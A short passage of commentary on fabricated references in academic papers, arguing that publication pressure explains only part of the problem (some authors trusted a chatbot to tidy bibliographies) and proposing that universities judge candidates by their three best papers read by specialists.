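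Pressure to publish explains less about fabricated references. Some come from authors with real results who trusted a chatbot to tidy a bibliography, and they might have done so without any pressure. Most researchers under pressure also don't buy papers. An editor with a suspicious manuscript can't wait for universities to change how they promote people.

Universities could still remove much of the reward for publishing many papers by asking candidates for their three best and having specialists read them. That would take far more time than counting papers, and the specialists could have favourites. But a candidate would gain nothing from buying a fourth paper, and would have to answer questions about the three they submitted.
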